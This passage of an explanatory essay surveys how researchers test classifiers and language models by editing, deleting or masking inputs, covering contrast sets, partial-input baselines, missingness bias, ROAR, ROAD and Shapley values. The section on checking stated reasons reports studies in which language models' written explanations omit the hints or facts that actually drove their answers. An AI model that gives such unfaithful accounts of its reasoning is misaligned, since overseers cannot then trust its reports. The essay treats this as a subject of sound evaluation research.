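Pham and colleagues also tried swapping just two nouns, which turned a question about marijuana and lung cancer into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" In duplicate-question detection, 86.90% of the correct predictions did not change after the swap. On film reviews the figure was 97.78%, but this is less worrying, because an unchanged prediction is an error only if the correct answer has changed, and swapping two nouns often leaves a reviewer's opinion the same.

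### Rewriting with a known answer

Nobody can say what the right answer to "did" is. If the tester instead replaces "Broncos" with "Panthers" in the question about where the team practiced, the right answer, according to the paragraph, becomes a place in San Jose. A model that still answers "Stanford University" is wrong, which suggests that it ignored the team's name.

Templates are the easiest way to produce many such edits. *Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to CheckList, a method that systematically replaces names, places and other variables within a sentence. With the template "I ate in {city} and the food was {adjective}", a sentiment classifier's output should stay the same when the city changes and reverse when "superb" becomes "awful". But the sentences all have the same form, and the paper cites evidence that fixed templates often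 bring out a language model's grammatical tendencies instead of the associations the tester is looking for.

In 2020, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had crowd workers revise film reviews to reverse their sentiment while changing as little else as possible. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did poorly on the revised ones. That year, Gardner and colleagues also proposed contrast sets, in which experts on a dataset make small changes to its test examples that usually change the correct answer. A model that gets the original right but the edited versions wrong has probably learned a rule that works only on the original examples.

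CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews that Abraham and colleagues published in 2022, has labels that help testers check the edits. Writers changed what a review said about the restaurant's food, service, ambience or noise. Other people then judged each aspect from the edited text and gave the review an overall star rating. A tester can compare how much an edit changed the human ratings with how much it changed the model's output, and can see whether an edit about service accidentally changed how people judged the food.

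Such accidents are hard to avoid. Here is an invented pair in which the writer wanted to change only the opinion of the service:

| | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Our waiter was charming, and we stayed for dessert. | Our waiter was so rude that we left before dessert. |
| Opinion of the service | good | bad |
| Length | 9 words | 10 words |
| Strength of the wording | plain | stronger, because of "so" |
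| Structure | two linked statements | a cause and its result |
| Implied facts | the guests stayed for dessert | the guests left early |

If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.95 to 0.05, the classifier may be responding to the rude waiter, the early departure or both. The smallest possible edit, "Our waiter was rude, and we stayed for dessert", keeps the guests at the restaurant but reads oddly, and the classifier might respond to the odd wording. A third version, "Our waiter was charming, but we left before dessert", would help show how much the early departure matters by itself.

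Edits meant to change only gender can change other things too. Pelossi and colleagues describe replacing "She" in the prompt "She decided to work as" with male names such as Luca and Eren, and say that only the chosen concept changes. But this edit also replaces a pronoun with a name, and the names suggest nationalities. "He decided to work as" would be a closer match.

### When half the input is enough

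Deleting words and rewriting them have given different impressions of models trained on SNLI and similar datasets. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, and their habits left clues to the answers. Words such as "no", "sleeping" and "cat" often appear in hypotheses that contradict the premise. A partial-input baseline exploits such clues. The researcher trains a new classifier on the hypotheses alone and measures how well it does.

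In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained a classifier on only the hypotheses in SNLI, and it reached 70% accuracy. An otherwise similar model given both the premise and the hypothesis reached 91%. Like the X-ray classifier that Maguolo and Nanni trained on images with the lungs blacked out, the hypothesis-only classifier shows what information the data contain. Some researchers had nevertheless used such results to dismiss models trained on the full input.

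Srikanth and Rudinger tested a full-input model directly. They took examples that a partial-input model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly, because these were the most likely to contain clues. They then rewrote the context to change the correct answer, but kept the target sentence, which contained the clues, the same. In one example, the target sentence, or hypothesis, says that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking the ox in a green field. The edited premise has her riding it through the Sahara, which changes the correct answer from contradiction to entailment, meaning that the hypothesis now follows from the premise.

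Srikanth and Rudinger made 600 edits, half of them to SNLI and half to a related dataset. Accuracy was 75% or 76% on the related dataset and between 76% and 90% for five of the six kinds of answer change in SNLI. For the sixth kind, from neutral to entailment, it was 42%, or 21 of 50 examples. Their summary describes the results as consistently above 70%, which overlooks that case. Still, a model that ignored the premises could not have produced the other figures. The tested model may well use both the clues and the premise, and in some examples it stayed confident in the old answer after the edit.

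The answer also depends on the dataset. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the edit by replacing each premise with one from a random other example. The two sentences should then be unrelated, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" ought to change its answer. Models trained on RTE did so in 97% to 100% of cases, but models trained on MNLI in only 46.9% to 81.8%. In SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, partial inputs also predict the answers well, yet the full-input models changed at least 97.6% of their predictions. A strong partial-input baseline is therefore a poor guide to whether a full-input model relies on only part of its input.

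This test works only if the two sentences in the new pair are unrelated. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 pairs per dataset by hand and found that every MNLI pair was unrelated but only 70% of SNLI pairs were, so they left SNLI out. SNLI's premises come from image captions, which often mention a man, woman or child, and a reader assumes that both sentences are about the same person. Srikanth and Rudinger relied on SNLI and a dataset derived from it, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. The two studies' edits also test different abilities. A model that only checked whether the two sentences shared words would do well with random premises, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, but might fail on a careful rewrite.

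A model's accuracy on ordinary examples doesn't show how much its answers depend on the premise. When Elazar and colleagues gave GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, nine worked MNLI examples in its prompt, its accuracy improved, but the share of answers that changed with the premise fell from 92.9% to about 62%. Training can fix this weakness. After one model was trained on randomly paired sentences labelled "neutral", the share rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy stayed at 89.3%.

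A dataset can still contain patterns that a classifier can exploit even if a partial-input baseline fails on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) show this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding code words to SNLI. The word A in the premise means entailment if the hypothesis contains B, neutral if it contains D and contradiction if it contains F. Other combinations work the same way, so neither code word alone reveals the label. A classifier that sees only one sentence can't use the code, but one that sees both can label every example correctly without understanding either sentence.

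They also found a shortcut of this kind in the original data. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.10%. When they added the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, so it solved about 15% of the examples that had seemed too hard for a shortcut. One hypothesis was "The young boy is crying", and the added noun was "camera". A person would learn almost nothing from this noun, but children near cameras in these captions are usually smiling, so the classifier correctly chose "contradiction".

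*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the same distinction to language-model judges, which read the record of a task that an AI agent failed and have to find the error. A clue in the record may predict where the error is without the judge using it, so the test moves the clue and leaves the error in place. If the judge's answer changes, the clue caused the change. The test also measures accuracy, because a judge might depend on a clue without simply choosing the place where it appears.

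### Checking a model's stated reasons

Editing a question can show whether a language model's explanation matches the facts that affect its answer. The tester lists the facts in the question, changes one at a time and measures how much each change affects the answer. Separately, the tester counts how often the model's explanations mention each fact. A language model's answers often vary from run to run, so the tester needs to run each version of the question several times to avoid mistaking chance variation for an effect of the edit.

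*Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures faithfulness as the correlation between the size of each fact's effect and how often the explanations cite that fact. The score is high when the explanations most often cite the facts with the largest effects, and negative when they tend to cite facts with smaller effects.

On one medical exam question, Anthropic's language model Claude scored −0.29. The patient's living conditions and medical history affected its answer most, with effects of 0.38 or more, but its explanations often omitted them and always mentioned the physical examination findings, which had an effect of only 0.05. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 0.15 on the same question. The examination findings affected its answer most, with an effect of 0.16, yet only 40% of its explanations mentioned them, while 64% mentioned medical history, which had an effect of 0.01.

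These results come from a single question chosen as an example, so they don't show how often the models' explanations mislead. Claude's omissions are stronger evidence against its explanations than GPT-3.5's mentions of the medical history are against its own, because GPT-3.5 may have relied on the history even though other facts supplied the same reason.

A language model also wrote the edited questions, and *Walk the Talk?* lists better edits and automatic error-checking as future work. If changing the patient's living conditions also made the patient sound older, the effect of 0.38 would be partly due to age.

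The tester can add a feature instead of changing one. In 2025, Yanda Chen and other researchers at Anthropic put hints to the answer into exam-style questions, found cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, and checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. They tried six kinds of hint, and models often mentioned the hint in fewer than 20% of these cases. With this design, the tester doesn't have to list everything in the question. However, it only tests inserted hints, and a model's reasoning might more often mention the facts that normally guide its answers.

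*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) edits the model's explanation. The model first answers the question from the explanation alone. It then rewrites the explanation, with as few changes as possible, to support a different answer, and answers again from the new version. If the answer changes as intended, the explanation contains enough information to determine it. This tests how the model reads an explanation, so the model could pass even if it originally reached its answer for some other reason and wrote the explanation afterwards.

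## When the edited input is unlike the training data

A photograph of a dog with a black square over its snout is unlike almost anything in a classifier's training data, whereas a rewritten review can still be an ordinary review. Nothing marks the square as a gap to ignore, so the network processes the black pixels in the same way as the fur around them. It detects straight edges, right angles and a flat dark area, which are also features of some of the classes it has learned.

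Researchers have proposed several ways to deal with this, but most of them also change what the test measures.

### Flatworms that become crossword puzzles

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph, first at random, then the most salient ones, then the least salient ones. ResNet-50 labelled the results "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". Black squares scattered over a picture do look a bit like a crossword. The researchers call this effect missingness bias, a systematic shift in predictions caused by how the tester removes features, not by the loss of the information in them.

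They then repeated the test on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. On the untouched photographs, ResNet-50 predicted the 1,000 classes about equally often. After they blacked out half the patches at random, its predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton.

A fall in accuracy alone would be weak evidence that the black patches caused the errors, since half of each picture was missing. Two other results suggest that they did. Predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were masked first. Jain and colleagues also compared the old and new labels using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and found that with a quarter of the image masked, the new labels were largely unrelated to the original ones.

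They chose the order of removal from a saliency map of ResNet-50, which they call a rough guide, so some of the "unimportant" patches may have mattered. But predictions also drifted towards mazes and crosswords when they removed patches at random.

Changing the colour to the dataset's average, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel didn't help much. The bias was weaker with very large patches. It also appeared in a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small adversarial changes to pixel values, so robustness to that kind of edit didn't carry over to black squares.

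In another experiment, Jain and colleagues removed people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether a model's list of the other objects stayed the same. With ResNet-50, blacking out the people often changed the list. A large black area can itself affect the output, so if "dog" disappears when the dog's owner is blacked out, the model doesn't necessarily rely on people to recognise dogs.

Less conspicuous fills, however, leave information behind. Blurring reduced the bias, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what many fully blurred images showed. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight ways to colour in superpixels and finds that filling each one with its own average colour hides less than using a single colour throughout. Average colours hide even less when the superpixels are smaller, because a small superpixel is already nearly uniform.

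### Measuring the shift

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on clean and on masked inputs. Let p_c be the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q_c the share of masked inputs. Then:

missingness bias = sum over all classes of q_c · log(q_c / p_c)

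This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose a model labels 500 of 1,000 brain scans "tumour" and 500 "healthy". After masking, it labels 200 "tumour" and 800 "healthy". With natural logarithms, the bias is 0.2 · log(0.4) + 0.8 · log(1.6), or 0.19.

Jain and colleagues instead used entropy, which measures how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes. If the model predicts all K classes equally often on clean inputs, the divergence equals log K minus the entropy on masked inputs, so the two measures contain the same information. The two can differ on a medical dataset with classes of unequal size.

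Neither measure tracks individual predictions. If masking turned 300 "tumour" predictions into "healthy" and 300 "healthy" predictions into "tumour", the bias would be zero even though 60% of the predictions had changed. A positive value isn't always a fault, because "healthy" is a reasonable prediction when the mask covers the tumour. Sridhar and colleagues partly addressed this by leaving the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be, unmasked, and the shift towards "healthy" persisted. In one of their examples, masking other parts of the scan changed the model's diagnosis even though the tumour remained visible.

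### Maps that depend on the fill colour

LIME runs the model on hundreds of these strange images for every explanation. Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the two lists of patches that LIME ranked highest by dividing the number of patches on both lists by the number on at least one list.

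If two lists of 20 patches have 5 in common, for example, they score 5/35, or 0.14. Two random lists of 20 from 196 patches would share about 2. The maps for ResNet-50 were almost as inconsistent as random ones, even though only the colour of the patches had changed, and the tester picks that colour more or less arbitrarily.

Jain and colleagues also checked the maps by removing the top-ranked patches first, much as Petsiuk and colleagues do for their deletion curves. They tested ResNet-50 with four kinds of map: the network's own, one from the same architecture trained from a different random start, one from a different architecture, and a random one. The predictions changed at about the same rate with all four. A version of Fong and Vedaldi's learned masks that fills with black also did no better than random. A steep deletion curve may therefore show only how much black pixels disrupt the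 network's predictions.

### Did the edit cause the change?

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that when accuracy falls after an edit, the tester can't tell whether the cause was lost information or an unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues think this question makes no sense for a single trained model. They reason that the output changed because the tester replaced some features, and that a model trained on such inputs might have reacted differently but would be a different model.

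Hase and colleagues also object that explanations based on unfamiliar inputs are "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg, because these explanations convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect. People who hear that a word was important to a prediction expect to learn how the model came to treat that word as evidence. But the model wasn't trained on inputs like these, so its behaviour on them depends heavily on its random initial weights and on settings its designer chose for other reasons.

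One example is a BERT model trained to label single words from a sentiment dictionary. Replacing the word with a mask token turns every input into the same single token, which did not appear in the training data for this task. Suppose two training runs both give "delightful" a probability of 0.95 for "positive", but one happens to give the mask token 0.5 and the other 0.9. The sensitivities are then 0.45 and 0.05, although both models have learned the same thing about "delightful".

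The first half of this argument is right, since hiding a snout under a grey square both removes the snout and adds a square. But a tester can separate the two effects in a single model by moving the square or changing its colour. In the dog example, a grey square over the owner lowered the score by only 0.02, which suggests that grey squares have little effect on that classifier, at least in that position. Jain and colleagues' eight colours are a similar control, and ResNet-50 failed it. Hooker and colleagues' question therefore does make sense for one trained model, but answering it takes more than one edit.

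If random initialisation matters more on unfamiliar inputs, as the second half of the argument claims, training a model on masked inputs should make test results vary less between training runs. Hase and colleagues trained ten models of each kind on each dataset. The confidence intervals in their main results reflect both the choice of test examples and differences between models, so they give only indirect evidence. After training on masked text, the interval was narrower in 39 of 40 comparisons for comprehensiveness, but in only 23 of 40 for sufficiency. Comprehensiveness scores also fell in nearly every comparison, which could have narrowed the intervals anyway. These results give some support to the argument, but a proper test would hold the examples fixed and vary only the random initialisation.

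### Repairs that change the question

The repairs alter different parts of the test: the fill, the list of inputs, the model or its output.

| Repair | Question that the result answers |
|---|---|
| Fill the gap with plausible content | What would this model predict if the region held something else that fits the picture? |
| Drop the patch from the input | What does this model predict from the other patches? |
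| Train the model on masked inputs | What does a model that has learned to cope with gaps predict from the rest? |
| Remove the pixels and retrain | How well can a new model do without these pixels? |
| Recalibrate the output | What does this model predict once a correction has offset the usual effect of masking? |

### Filling the gap with plausible content

The obvious remedy for a strange black square is to fill the area with something more normal. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compared five fills for superpixels: the average colour of the dataset, a colour sampled from the image, content from a random training photograph, a simple interpolation from nearby pixels, and content from a diffusion model, which can generate realistic detail that matches the surroundings. It removed superpixels in random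 order and recorded how well the original prediction held up. If the prediction deteriorates quickly, the fill itself is probably confusing the classifier.

Filling the gaps with a diffusion model worked best. Filling them with pieces of other photographs worked badly, even though every piece was natural. Blücher and colleagues think this is because the mixed images gave the classifier contradictory evidence, as would happen if part of a lorry replaced a dog's head. Smaller superpixels improved the two methods that fill a gap based on its surroundings, because a small gap is easier to fill convincingly, but made the simpler fills worse.

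However, a prediction may also stay nearly the same because the generator restores the evidence that was removed. A diffusion model given a picture of a dog without a snout will probably fill in a snout. The dog classifier might then give a probability of 0.90, compared with 0.52 for the grey square, so the sensitivity would be 0.02. That result would be a good measure of whether this particular snout adds anything to what the rest of the picture already implies, but a badly misleading test of whether the classifier uses snouts.

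Replacing removed words with plausible ones doesn't necessarily help with text either. When Hase and colleagues averaged predictions over words that a language model rated as likely, accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best removal method. One reason may be that a plausible word can add new evidence. A language model can finish "The film was" with "wonderful" or "dreadful", and either word would affect a sentiment classifier's prediction more than a mask token would.

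### Leaving the patch out

A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides small filters across the whole image, so every pixel must have a value. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that represents the patch and its position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens for the patches they wanted to remove, without replacing them.

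With this method, a transformer of similar size to ResNet-50 kept predicting a wide range of classes, and often kept its original prediction when large parts of the image were missing. When its prediction changed, the new label was usually related to the old one. For the flatworm, it predicted either "flatworm" or "sea slug". Its LIME maps passed the check that ResNet-50 had failed. Removing the patches highlighted in the transformer's own map changed its predictions fastest, followed by those in the map of a copy trained from a different random start. Removing patches chosen by random maps or ResNet-50's maps had little effect.

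LIME's maps for the transformer were perfectly consistent across the eight colours, but this isn't evidence for the method, because patches were removed rather than filled with a colour. Better evidence comes from a second transformer, which Jain and colleagues trained with half the patches missing. It reacted to missing patches much as the ordinary one did. An incomplete set of tokens is also unlike the ordinary transformer's training data, but it made little difference here.

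The transformer was less biased than ResNet-50 even when Jain and colleagues blacked out its patches, and dropping the tokens reduced the bias further. So the architecture or its training accounts for some of the improvement. But a vision transformer can still fail with black patches, as the one in Sridhar and colleagues' example did when it missed the visible tumour. Built-in support for missing inputs can fail too. Sridhar and colleagues tested XGBoost, a method based on decision trees that accepts blank entries in a table, and leaving entries blank seemed to make the bias worse on two of their three tabular datasets.

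Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, propose a similar method for convolutional networks. They also apply the mask to the intermediate layers, so that the network processes only the visible part of the image, and report much less missingness bias. They warn, however, that the shape of a mask can reveal the class. Cutting out a dog exactly along its outline leaves a dog-shaped hole. Dropping tokens doesn't prevent this, because the remaining tokens keep their positions and so preserve the shape of the gap to the nearest patch.

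### Training on masked inputs

Masked inputs are no longer unfamiliar if the model has trained on them. In Counterfactual Training, Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every training example, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on text with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the choice between mask tokens, deletion and the other replacements made very little difference.

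The explanations scored worse, with comprehensiveness falling by up to 24.16 points for the best of a set of randomly chosen explanations. Hase and colleagues don't count this against the method. They think the earlier scores were high because it was easy to find words whose removal pushed an unprepared model's confidence to one extreme or the other. They also think it would be a mistake to prefer that model because it seems easier to explain.

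Jain and colleagues got a similar result with images. After they trained ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out, its predictions changed less readily, and its own LIME map did better than the other three.

These results describe the newly trained model, not one already in use, as with the classifier that Formby and colleagues trained on masked images. Whoever trains the model must also decide how it should respond to fragments of text. Hase and colleagues keep the original label even when 95% of the words are gone, so the model learns to predict confidently from the few that remain, and its output may hardly change when it loses a feature it uses. Feng and colleagues trained their models to be less confident on fragments. Both kinds of model did about as well as before on ordinary text. A developer who tests what the model learned from its data therefore gets an answer that depends partly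 on how someone chose to train it on fragments.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues compare methods for making attribution maps by training the network after removing pixels, a procedure they call RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). The tester computes a map for every training and test image and replaces the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour. The tester then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. This is repeated for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, with five networks trained each time. Better maps should produce a larger drop in accuracy.

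Their main argument for retraining comes from an experiment that removed pixels at random. ResNet-50 scored 76.68% on clean ImageNet photographs. With 90% of the pixels replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. A new ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%.

Retraining recovered all but about 13 of the 76 points lost. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still in the images, but the original network couldn't use it. This is strong evidence that a collapse after masking doesn't necessarily mean the tester removed something important. The result doesn't show that the original network normally classifies photographs from scattered pixels.

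By this test, three standard kinds of map did no better than ranking the pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps from several noisy copies of an image, did far better.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the maps. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have carried the same information.

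Hooker and colleagues compared a linear model's accuracy with and without retraining on artificial data with 16 features. Four features contained a weak signal about the label, and all 16 contained the same random noise, typically about ten times as strong as the signal. They then removed features in what they considered the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that had no signal. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until those 12 features were gone, which Hooker and colleagues consider the correct result for a bad ranking.

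But the original model did use those 12 features. A linear model can recover a weak signal by subtracting noise, and features that contain only noise are ideal for this, so least-squares fitting, the method used here, will generally give them nonzero weights. The early fall in accuracy therefore correctly showed that the original model relied on them. The retrained model learned to cancel the noise using the four remaining features. ROAR correctly showed that the task can be done without the other 12, which is a fact about the data rather than the original model.

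### What ROAR rewards

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another problem with retraining. Suppose a network must tell whether an object is on the left or right of an image, and a good map marks the object. Removing the marked pixels leaves a blank area where the object was. The retrained network can learn to use the position of the blank area, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

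They express this with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the image after removal and filling, then:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third is the information the mask adds once the filled image is known. If the fill is a reserved colour, the mask can be worked out from the image, so the third term is zero and the information in the mask's shape counts in full.

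Their alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes the mask hard to detect by filling the gap with values estimated from neighbouring pixels, plus some noise. They report that retraining then makes no significant difference to the results, so the tester can skip it, which cuts computation by up to 99%. Without retraining, the tester is also examining the original network again.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) shows that a map can get a better score while containing less information about the model. For example, images might have two pixels, with a label that depends only on the first. An accurate map marks the pixel the model relies on, which for some models is the second. A map that always marks the first pixel is the same for every model, so it contains no information about any of them. But it gets the best possible score, because removing the first pixel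 removes all the image's information about the label.

To see whether this happens in practice, they blurred real maps without using the model or the image, so the blurring couldn't add information about the model. They compared the blurred and original maps on three image datasets, with nine kinds of map and with 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels removed, for a total of 81 comparisons.

| Evaluation | Better score after taking the local maximum | Better score after Gaussian blur |
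|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

These counts include some very small improvements. Blurring may also make a map more useful even though it adds no information, as averaging several noisy measurements can give a better estimate than any single one. So a better score after blurring doesn't prove that ROAR is wrong.

Two random masks give more convincing evidence that a retrained network's accuracy depends on how the removed pixels are arranged. On a dataset of bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed half the pixels, either scattered at random or in one random rectangle. A retrained network reached an accuracy of 71% with the scattered pixels missing and 28% with the rectangle missing, so the rectangle would count as a much better explanation, even though neither mask contains any information about a model. With 90% removed, the accuracies were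 62% and 5%. The 63.53% in Hooker and colleagues' experiment must also be due in large part to the scattering, which leaves a few pixels in every part of the photograph.

Smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy across the different kinds of map, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. Some methods may have done well on ROAR partly because their maps were smooth. Song and colleagues recommend reporting each map's smoothness next to its score, rather than giving up ROAR or ROAD.

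### Correcting the output

Retraining a large network is expensive, and outsiders usually can't do it. Sridhar and colleagues leave the network as it is and correct its output. Their method, MCal, takes the list z of raw class scores and replaces it with:

R(z) = W·z + b

W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants, one per class. The tester masks many inputs and fits W and b so that the corrected output on each masked input matches the network's prediction on the unmasked input. With two classes, this means fitting only six numbers. The fitting problem has no local optima worse than the best solution, so repeated runs should reach equally good solutions. The recommended approach is to fit a separate correction for each level of masking, because the bias depends on how much of the input is missing.

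Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. It often reduced missingness bias more than retraining the network or changing its architecture did. On brain scans, it also improved the sufficiency of explanations from LIME and from SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. MCal didn't reduce accuracy on clean inputs. They conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial effect in the output, and that the network's internal processing may not need fixing.

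That conclusion goes a little far, because MCal can only help where the network still distinguishes the masked scans and their scores have merely shifted. If the network gives two masked scans the same scores, MCal gives them the same corrected scores, even if one shows a tumour and the other doesn't. It is also questionable to fit MCal to the original prediction even when the mask covers the tumour. The correction then offsets the average effect of masking, including the part that comes from a real loss of evidence.

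MCal needs the raw scores, which some companies that sell access to language models don't release. It can also overfit when there are many classes. A full table for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would have about a million weights, and Sridhar and colleagues suggest a simpler table in such cases.

### Rankings that depend on the fill

The choice of fill affects research as well as individual maps, because researchers often use removal tests to show that a new attribution method is better than older ones. Blücher and colleagues built 40 versions of the test by combining the five fills, four numbers of superpixels and two differently trained ResNet-50 networks. They used each version to rank the same attribution methods, including a random one, on 100 ImageNet photographs.

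The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings when they removed the most important superpixels first, and 23 when they removed the least important first. Someone promoting a particular method could pick the version in which it did best. The random ranking beat established methods with the fills that disturbed the classifier most. Of the choices that varied between versions, the fill had the largest effect on how well predictions survived, and the shape of the superpixels had the smallest.

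Blücher and colleagues suggest combining the two orders by taking the area under the curve when the least important superpixels are removed first and subtracting the area when the most important are removed first. A disruptive fill lowers both curves, so much of its effect cancels out. For example, if a map's areas are 0.70 and 0.30 with a gentle fill, and 0.50 and 0.10 with a harsh one, the difference is 0.40 in both cases.

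With this measure, the rankings agreed across the different fills. It is a sensible way to keep the choice of fill from determining the ranking, but a consistent ranking can still be wrong, because the rankings would also agree if all the fills failed in the same way, for instance by leaving the outline of the dog visible.

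## When several features carry the same evidence

Even a perfect fill, one that removed the snout from the dog photograph and added nothing else, could still fail to show that the classifier uses snouts if the ears alone are enough for the same answer. The photograph then contains two sufficient reasons for that answer, which philosophers call overdetermination.

### Two matches in a dry forest

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) describes two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a different part of a dry forest. Either match alone is enough to burn down the whole forest. Under the but-for test, the law's usual test for a cause, something is a cause only if the result would not have happened without it. If either match were removed, the other would still burn down the forest, so neither match passes the test, although nothing else started the fire.

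Halpern and Pearl ask the same question but change the rest of the story. To judge whether one arsonist's match was a cause, they suppose that the other arsonist never lit his. Whether the forest burns then depends on the first match, so that match was a cause. They limit which changes can be supposed, since otherwise almost anything could count as a cause. Roughly, the forest must still burn under the supposed change as long as the match in question falls.

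In another version of the story, the forest burns only if both matches fall, so each match passes the ordinary but-for test. Each match is therefore a cause in both versions under Halpern and Pearl's definition, so knowing that a match is a cause doesn't show whether one match would have been enough.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) is stricter and allows other facts to be held fixed only as they actually were. Because the other match was lit, it can't be held fixed as unlit. If either match is enough to start the fire, only the two together count as a cause, and each is part of that cause. If the fire needs both, each is a cause by itself. Halpern also considers an election that candidate A wins by 17 votes to 2. No single voter made the difference, but A would have lost by 9 votes to 10 if any eight supporters had switched, so on this definition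 each group of eight supporters is a cause of the victory.

*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls this family of definitions by far the most influential and says that dozens of papers have tried to improve on it. Halpern himself knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one. A tester can use both ideas without settling the dispute, by hiding one feature to see whether another now matters or by looking for the smallest group of features whose removal changes the output.

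### The same two cases in a classifier

Let a and b be two features, such as the snout and the ears, and let the output be 1 if the classifier recognises a dog and 0 if it doesn't. An OR model outputs 1 if at least one of the features is present, and an AND model outputs 1 only if both are.

| Visible features | Output of the OR model | Output of the AND model |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 1 |
| a only | 1 | 0 |
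| b only | 1 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

When both features are present, hiding either one leaves the OR model's output at 1, but hiding both drops it to 0. A tester who hides only one feature at a time will wrongly conclude that the model uses neither. Hiding either feature drops the AND model's output from 1 to 0, so the two effects sum to 2, even though the output can fall by only 1.

The results reverse if the tester starts with both features hidden and reveals one. Each feature then adds 1 in the OR model and nothing in the AND model. Reporting the effects of both hiding and revealing features, as *ERASER* does with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, distinguishes the two models.

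A search for a small set of features can leave out others that the classifier uses. In Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game, the smallest mask that removes the class has to cover both features of the OR model, but only one feature of the AND model. In their preservation game, one feature is enough to keep the class in the OR model. The resulting map might show only the snout, and a reader could easily infer that the ears don't matter. Covert and colleagues warn that such methods are liable to select only one of a group of correlated features.

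Even the complete table of outputs doesn't show which features the network used on a given image. In an example Halpern takes from the philosophical literature, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. The bottle breaks if either of them throws, as in the OR model, yet most people would say that Suzy broke it. To get that verdict, Halpern has to add variables that record whose rock hit the bottle. Similarly, a network might use the ears only when it detects no snout. It would produce the same four outputs as a network that always uses both, so the tester would have to examine internal activity to distinguish them.

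### Sharing the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its players. For a classifier, the players are the features and the earnings are the output. Let v(S) be the output when the model has only the features in the set S. To find the Shapley value of feature i, the tester reveals the features one at a time, notes how much the output changes when i appears, and averages that change over every possible order:

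φ_i = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here d is the number of features and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are two orders.

| Order | OR model: a adds | OR model: b adds | AND model: a adds | AND model: b adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
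| a, then b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b, then a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

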